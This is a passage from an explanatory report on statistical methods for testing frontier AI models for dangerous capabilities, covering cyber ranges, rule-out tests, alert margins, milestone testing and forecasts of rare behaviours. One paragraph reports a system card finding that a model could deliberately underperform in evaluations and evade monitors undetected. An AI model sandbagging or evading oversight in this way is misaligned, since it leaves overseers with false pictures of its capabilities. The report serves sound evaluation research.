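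Naam still finds a larger gap than that. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. That adjustment is hard to get right because such faults act as lapses, to which an 80% threshold is very sensitive. The gap at 80% is therefore weaker evidence than the 50% comparison, though both gaps are in the same direction.

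A fixed set of tasks avoids a problem with records of real work, which is that people may delegate different tasks as agents improve. OpenAI warns that its staff may have done this, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers hand over harder work once the easy work succeeds, the success rate will understate progress.

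### What a sequential design would save

An adaptive tester could match METR's precision for one model with far fewer trials. Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. With a slope of 0.41, Oron's benchmark for a staircase gives a standard error of $4.9/\sqrt n$ doublings after $n$ trials, so about 26 trials on different tasks near the threshold would match that, compared with the more than a thousand METR used. With eight trials, the standard error would be 1.7 doublings, compared with 0.7 on the steeper example curve.

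Most of the reduction in trials comes from dropping repeated attempts at the same task. With a within-task correlation of 0.7, eight attempts at a task give about as much information as 1.4 independent trials. Running every task once instead of eight times would cut the number of trials by seven-eighths and widen the error bar by only about 16%. A tester could still repeat tasks that give surprising results.

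Skipping tasks far from the threshold saves money mainly when testing weak systems. For a system with a 15-minute horizon, the tester can skip the 31 longest tasks, which cost the most. For a strong system, the tester can skip only the short tasks, which cost almost nothing. Under AISI's model of token use, a 12-hour task uses 100 to 720 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

A sequential design cannot make up for the lack of hard tasks. A staircase for Opus 4.6 would need many tasks both above and below 12 hours, but METR's set has none above 30 hours. On Mythos, the staircase would move up to the longest tasks and stay there, giving the same lower bound with fewer trials.

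Comparisons between models would suffer. When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy task raises both estimates and partly cancels out in the difference. Suppose each horizon has a standard error $\sigma$ of one doubling, and the two errors have a correlation $c$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

With $c=0.75$, the standard error is 0.7 doublings. If each model gets its own tasks, $c$ falls towards zero and the standard error rises towards 1.4 doublings. METR's author says that shared tasks make comparisons only "a bit" more precise, so the real correlation may be lower than in this example.

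The tester would also lose most of the evidence about the curve. Researchers found the flat stretch and the effect of easy-task failures because every model had attempted tasks of every length. A staircase near 12 hours would have shown neither. When METR found errors in its fit, it could correct the published horizons without running new trials. With a staircase, a scoring error changes which tasks the model attempts next, so correcting the score later does not recover the missing trials.

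A tester can keep much of both by running a small common set once on every model, with a few tasks at each length, and then using the remaining trials for fresh tasks near the estimated threshold. The common set allows comparisons and shows how often models fail easy tasks. The tester can pool the slope estimate across models, which predicted best in METR's own tests.

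## Deciding from few trials whether a danger threshold is reached

Even with a very rough threshold estimate, the developer has to decide whether the system is below the danger threshold, has reached it, or whether the trials are inconclusive. A few passes may be enough to show that a system has a dangerous capability, but showing that it lacks one takes more trials, and the developer also has to trust the elicitation.

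### Ruling a capability out

A rule-out test uses tasks easier than the dangerous ones, which a dangerous system would almost certainly pass. Suppose the danger threshold is the earlier 50% success rate on four-hour network intrusions, and the success curve has a slope of $k=1$ per doubling. A system exactly at the threshold would pass 88% of one-hour intrusions, so it would fail two in a row only 1.4% of the time. Two failures on different one-hour tasks are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a system is below the threshold. Reaching the same conclusion with four-hour tasks would require five failures.

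| Human time for the task | Failures needed, no lapses | Failures needed, 10% lapses | Failures needed, 50% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 h | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 h | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 min | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers depend on the slope of the curve. With the much shallower curve that METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, the tester needs three failures on one-hour tasks instead of two.

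Such a test is likely to succeed only if the system is far below the danger threshold. A system with a 15-minute midpoint fails two one-hour tasks 78% of the time, but one with a two-hour midpoint fails both only 7% of the time, although it is still one doubling short of the threshold. As systems improve, developers therefore lose the rule-out tests that take the fewest resources. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview passed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cybersecurity set on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. More trials on those tasks could not show that the model is below a danger threshold.

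Ruling out a dangerous capability also assumes that the system is trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, so they show an ability rather than a tendency. Still, failures by a model with this ability are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

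### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what a developer can do while the trials are inconclusive. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks severe risks, the company had assessed its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

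OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The firm finding came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

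OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious ones disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

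These successes are much stronger evidence than the same number of failures would have been, because a single working attack on a hardened browser shows that the model can produce one. If Astra had made one attempt on each of the 20 newer vulnerabilities and failed every time, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar ones would still have been 14%.

Successes on one browser and one operating system are not enough on their own to meet the "many" in OpenAI's definition. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or number of targets, so experts have to judge when the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI can therefore act on unusual evidence, such as the two unknown vulnerabilities, but outsiders will find the decision hard to check.

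Other developers leave similar room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework attached no measurable condition to words such as "severe".

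### Alert levels and the spacing of tests

Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer can create this margin by setting an alert level below the danger threshold and acting when a system reaches the alert level.

Testing a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, is a search along the scale of model capability. Unlike a staircase procedure, it moves in only one direction, because each version is usually more capable than the last. If a model passes the alert level just after one test, the developer won't find out until the next test. By then the model may have passed the danger threshold too.

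Measure everything in doublings of task length. Let $g$ be the most that the model's threshold can grow between tests, $e$ the gain that better elicitation might bring later, and $u$ the amount by which a test might underestimate the threshold. A margin $M$ prevents the model from overshooting the danger threshold if

$$M \ge g + e + u$$

With a smaller margin, the model can overshoot by up to $g+e+u-M$ doublings before the developer acts.

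Suppose the developer tests every three months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks frontier models could do had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length grows by 0.64 doublings between tests. The developer also allows one doubling for later elicitation. An eight-trial staircase on the example curve has a standard error of 0.7 doublings, so a one-sided 95% allowance for underestimation adds 1.16 doublings. The three amounts add up to a margin of 2.8 doublings, so for a danger threshold of four hours, the developer should set the alert level at about 34 minutes.

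Quadrupling the trials to 32 halves the allowance for underestimation but raises the alert level only to about 52 minutes, because growth and elicitation then make up most of the margin. More frequent tests or better elicitation may then help more than further trials. Adding the three allowances together is deliberately cautious, because the three errors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. An alert this early will also go off for many systems that are not dangerous, so a larger evaluation is a sensible first response.

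The growth term is the hardest to bound. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trend. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated network attack that no model had solved before. Anyone counting only public releases would have missed that change. If growth between two tests were two doublings instead of 0.64, the system in the example could overshoot by 1.4 doublings and reach a threshold of about ten hours. Developers can reduce this risk by testing after a set amount of training or a jump in other scores, as well as on a regular schedule.

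A developer that learns it has overshot the threshold can bisect its saved checkpoints to find where the model crossed it. This would show how fast the capability grew and how closely to space the next tests, though it would not undo a release.

### The chance of missing a crossing

The margin calculation assumes that a test always gives an estimate near the truth. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can miss a capability. They place every test on one scale of danger, and their estimate is the most severe danger that any test detects. Tests above the system's true level never detect danger, and tests below it detect danger only some of the time, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

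Let $r(y)$ be the detection rate at danger level $y$, and let $y_t$ be the system's true level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than $\hat y$ is

$$F(\hat y) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the detection rate is a constant $k$, a system that has passed the danger threshold by $d$ levels goes undetected with probability $e^{-kd}$. The estimate is on average about $1/k$ levels too low.

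Bova and colleagues put the danger threshold at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and let the system's danger rise by one level per time step. The table gives the chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing by level 10. The detection rates are those that reproduce their reported results.

| Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Crossing missed | Average delay if detected |
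|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

In the last two rows, the tests become sparse one level above the threshold. A developer with weak tests depends on further chances to notice the danger at higher levels, and sparse testing removes those chances. The short delay in the last row is misleading because it leaves out the 41% of cases in which the tests never detect the crossing.

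The detection rate can be translated into trials. If each level has $m$ trials on independent tasks and the system passes each with probability $s$, all the trials over $d$ levels fail with probability $(1-s)^{md}$. This equals $e^{-kd}$ when

$$k = -m\ln(1-s)$$

With a 30% pass rate, a detection rate of 2 requires about six trials per level, and a rate of 0.5 requires one or two. Lapses lower $s$, which lowers the detection rate. A fault that affects every test is worse, because the trials fail together and the formula no longer applies.

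Bova and colleagues do not estimate these rates for any real evaluation, and they expect their assumptions to fail in practice because dangers rarely fit on a single scale and real tests sometimes produce false successes. Their main advice, which does not depend on exact rates, is to divide a testing budget between dangers near the current estimate and more severe ones. Testing only near the estimate falls behind when progress is fast, while testing only for more severe dangers gives no warning that a threshold is approaching.

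### Three completions in ten and six in ten

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. In "The Last Ones", the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so AISI runs only a few.

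The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The exact 95% intervals are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. These overlap widely, and the Wilson intervals, 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, overlap almost as much.

If the two models had the same success rate, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three 37% of the time. The result still slightly favours Mythos Preview. With uniform priors, the probability that it has the higher success rate on this range is about 90%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

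This comparison may not matter for a danger threshold, because both models can complete the attack, and one genuine completion is enough to establish that. One would also have been enough for AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, but those earlier failures were weak evidence that models could not do it, as any short run of failures would be.

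Ten attempts on one range are weak evidence about other networks, and AISI does not use the ranges to estimate time horizons because it has only two. The simulated networks are also small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. Completing a range shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but deciding whether it reaches a danger threshold for attacks on well-defended companies would require harder tests. AISI says it is adding active defences.

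### When an attacker can try again

As noted earlier, a system that usually fails can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $B$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^B$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 92%. OpenAI already measures its safeguards in a similar way. In one jailbreak test in its system card, the model gets credit only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attacks.

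Allowing for retries makes a capability much harder to rule out. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that an attacker with $B$ attempts has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of succeeding. The number of independent failures needed, with no success, is

$$n = B\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Attempts by the attacker | At most 50% chance of success | At most 10% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
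| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 50 | 217 | 1,422 | 14,904 |

The developer needs several times as many trials as the attacker has attempts, even to show that the attacker will probably fail. If each trial costs \$10 to \$100, an evaluation is unlikely to include as many trials as the lower right of this table requires. A developer worried about persistent attackers has to rely on easier rule-out tasks or on safeguards that limit retries.

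Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate how much retries help. Suppose a system succeeds on 10% of attempts against half of all targets and can never break into the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, but 50 attempts against one random target have only about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. The strong within-task correlation in agent tests suggests that many real tasks are like this. An attacker who will accept any victim can switch targets, so the independence assumption is more accurate in that case.

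The consequences of a failure also matter. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail a thousand times unnoticed, but an intruder in a live network may alert the defenders with the first mistake. In that case, the relevant measure is the success rate of a single attempt. Developers therefore need to state how many attempts they assume when they set a danger threshold.

### Milestones and expert help

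When complete successes are too rare to observe, a tester can measure parts of the task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this in 2024. They divided a task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state before each one, and multiplied the success rates.

Testing a task's milestones separately gives a much more precise estimate of how often an agent completes the task. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 complete runs, it will attempt the second milestone only about five times. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about as much work as those complete runs, since each milestone covers only part of the task, and the estimate has roughly a tenth of the variance.

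Multiplying the milestone success rates is valid only if every route to the goal passes through the milestones in order. Højmark and colleagues tested this later in 2024 on ten agent tasks, with 100 runs of each task and each milestone. When they counted only runs that completed the milestones in order, the estimates mostly agreed with the true success rates. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate lay outside the 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. Agents had skipped milestones, reordered them or found other solutions, so the estimates were too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

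The prepared states can also bias the estimate. On one task, Højmark and colleagues started the second milestone from the agent's own poor solutions to the first, and the estimate fell well below the true rate of 1%. When they started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate was 4.3%.

When an agent failed every attempt at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes $N$ continuations, and an expert picks the first useful one from a list sorted by the model's probabilities. Picking the $i$-th continuation counts as $\log_2\bigl(i(i+1)\bigr)$ bits of help, equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$.

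Even the first item on the list counts as one bit and halves the estimated success rate, so an agent that needs no help over ten steps gets an estimate of one in 1,024. Adding trivial steps to a task lowers the estimate further without making the task harder. The number of bits may show whether one model needs less help than another on the same task, but it can't be used as a probability when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

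Milestone failures also depend heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a task with four milestones from the 2024 evaluation. Two Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues had put the upper limit on the chance of success in one complete attempt below one in 2,700.

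Let $p$ be the success rate at every one of $k$ milestones, and let $B$ be the number of attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs $k$ successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs only $k$ successes in total. When success is rare, the chances of completing the task are approximately

$$B\,p^k \quad\text{(back to the start)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}\quad\text{(progress kept)}$$

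Forty failures are consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate as high as 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that always returns to the start has about a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, while one that keeps its progress has a 98% chance.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, if the chance of completion must stay below 1%, the record can cover 185 attempts when failures erase all progress and ten when they erase none. The gap grows for stricter guarantees. To show that a million attempts have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones, a tester would need about 1,200 failures if failures erase all progress and 16 million if they erase none.

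Real attacks probably fall between the two. An intruder who stays hidden keeps any stolen passwords, but a defender who resets the machines and passwords erases that progress. The calculation also assumes that success rates from the prepared states are at least as high as those in a real attack, at every point and whatever has happened before. Trials on the milestones cannot test this assumption. Alternative routes of the kind Højmark and colleagues observed void the guarantee.

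### Forecasts from elicitation probabilities

A tester can use a model's output probabilities to detect a rare behaviour that no trial has produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. A prompt that the model refuses in every trial may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, a tester can calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear.

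Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, suggests that the highest score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the most effective prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most effective in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts shrank the exponent by a third. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 prompts, should shrink it by a third again, to about $-2.7$, or a probability of about 0.2%. At 100,000 prompts, the forecast is 1.7%.

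In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Of the forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts from a single small set of prompts still vary, because they depend on just ten values.

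This works best for short answers that the tester can specify in advance. An agent can break into a network in many different ways, and no single calculation gives their total probability. The tester would have to estimate each task's success rate from the repeated runs that the method was meant to avoid. The method also assumes that attackers draw their prompts from the same distribution as the tester and do not adapt to the model's answers. For a system that fails mostly because it refuses, the forecasts could still show a developer that refusals will fail at large scale.

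### Grading by difficulty level

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a more direct way to turn trials into a grade. The firm builds a separate set of tasks for each difficulty level, runs each task several times and plots the success rate at every level. The grade is the difficulty level at which the measured success rate crosses a value chosen in advance, such as 10%.

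A low success rate suits a danger threshold better than 50% does when attackers can retry. At 10% per attempt, seven independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. The example curve with a two-hour midpoint falls to 10% at about nine hours.

That point is hard to find with few trials. The system passes 12% of eight-hour tasks, so it has a 53% chance of failing five in a row. A tester who relied on those failures alone would grade it too low. Low targets are also especially sensitive to false successes, as shown earlier.

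Irregular separates this grade from the judgment about risk. An attack usually needs several capabilities, and more than one combination may make it possible. Analysts list the minimum level of each capability for every combination, and a system poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one of them. A system that can only write deceptive emails would not count as an autonomous network attacker, but it would if it also had even basic skill at exploiting software and moving through a network.

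This procedure needs trials at every level, whereas a staircase or bisection would need fewer trials. AISI's range results, OpenAI's set of 20 vulnerabilities and the milestone tests also came from fixed tasks, not from a search in which each result determines the next difficulty. Phuong and colleagues came closest to a sequential design. They turned to milestones only after every complete run had failed, and to expert help only after every run at a milestone had failed. But each change made the task easier, and no success led back to a harder version, so their procedure could not settle around a chosen success rate as a staircase does.
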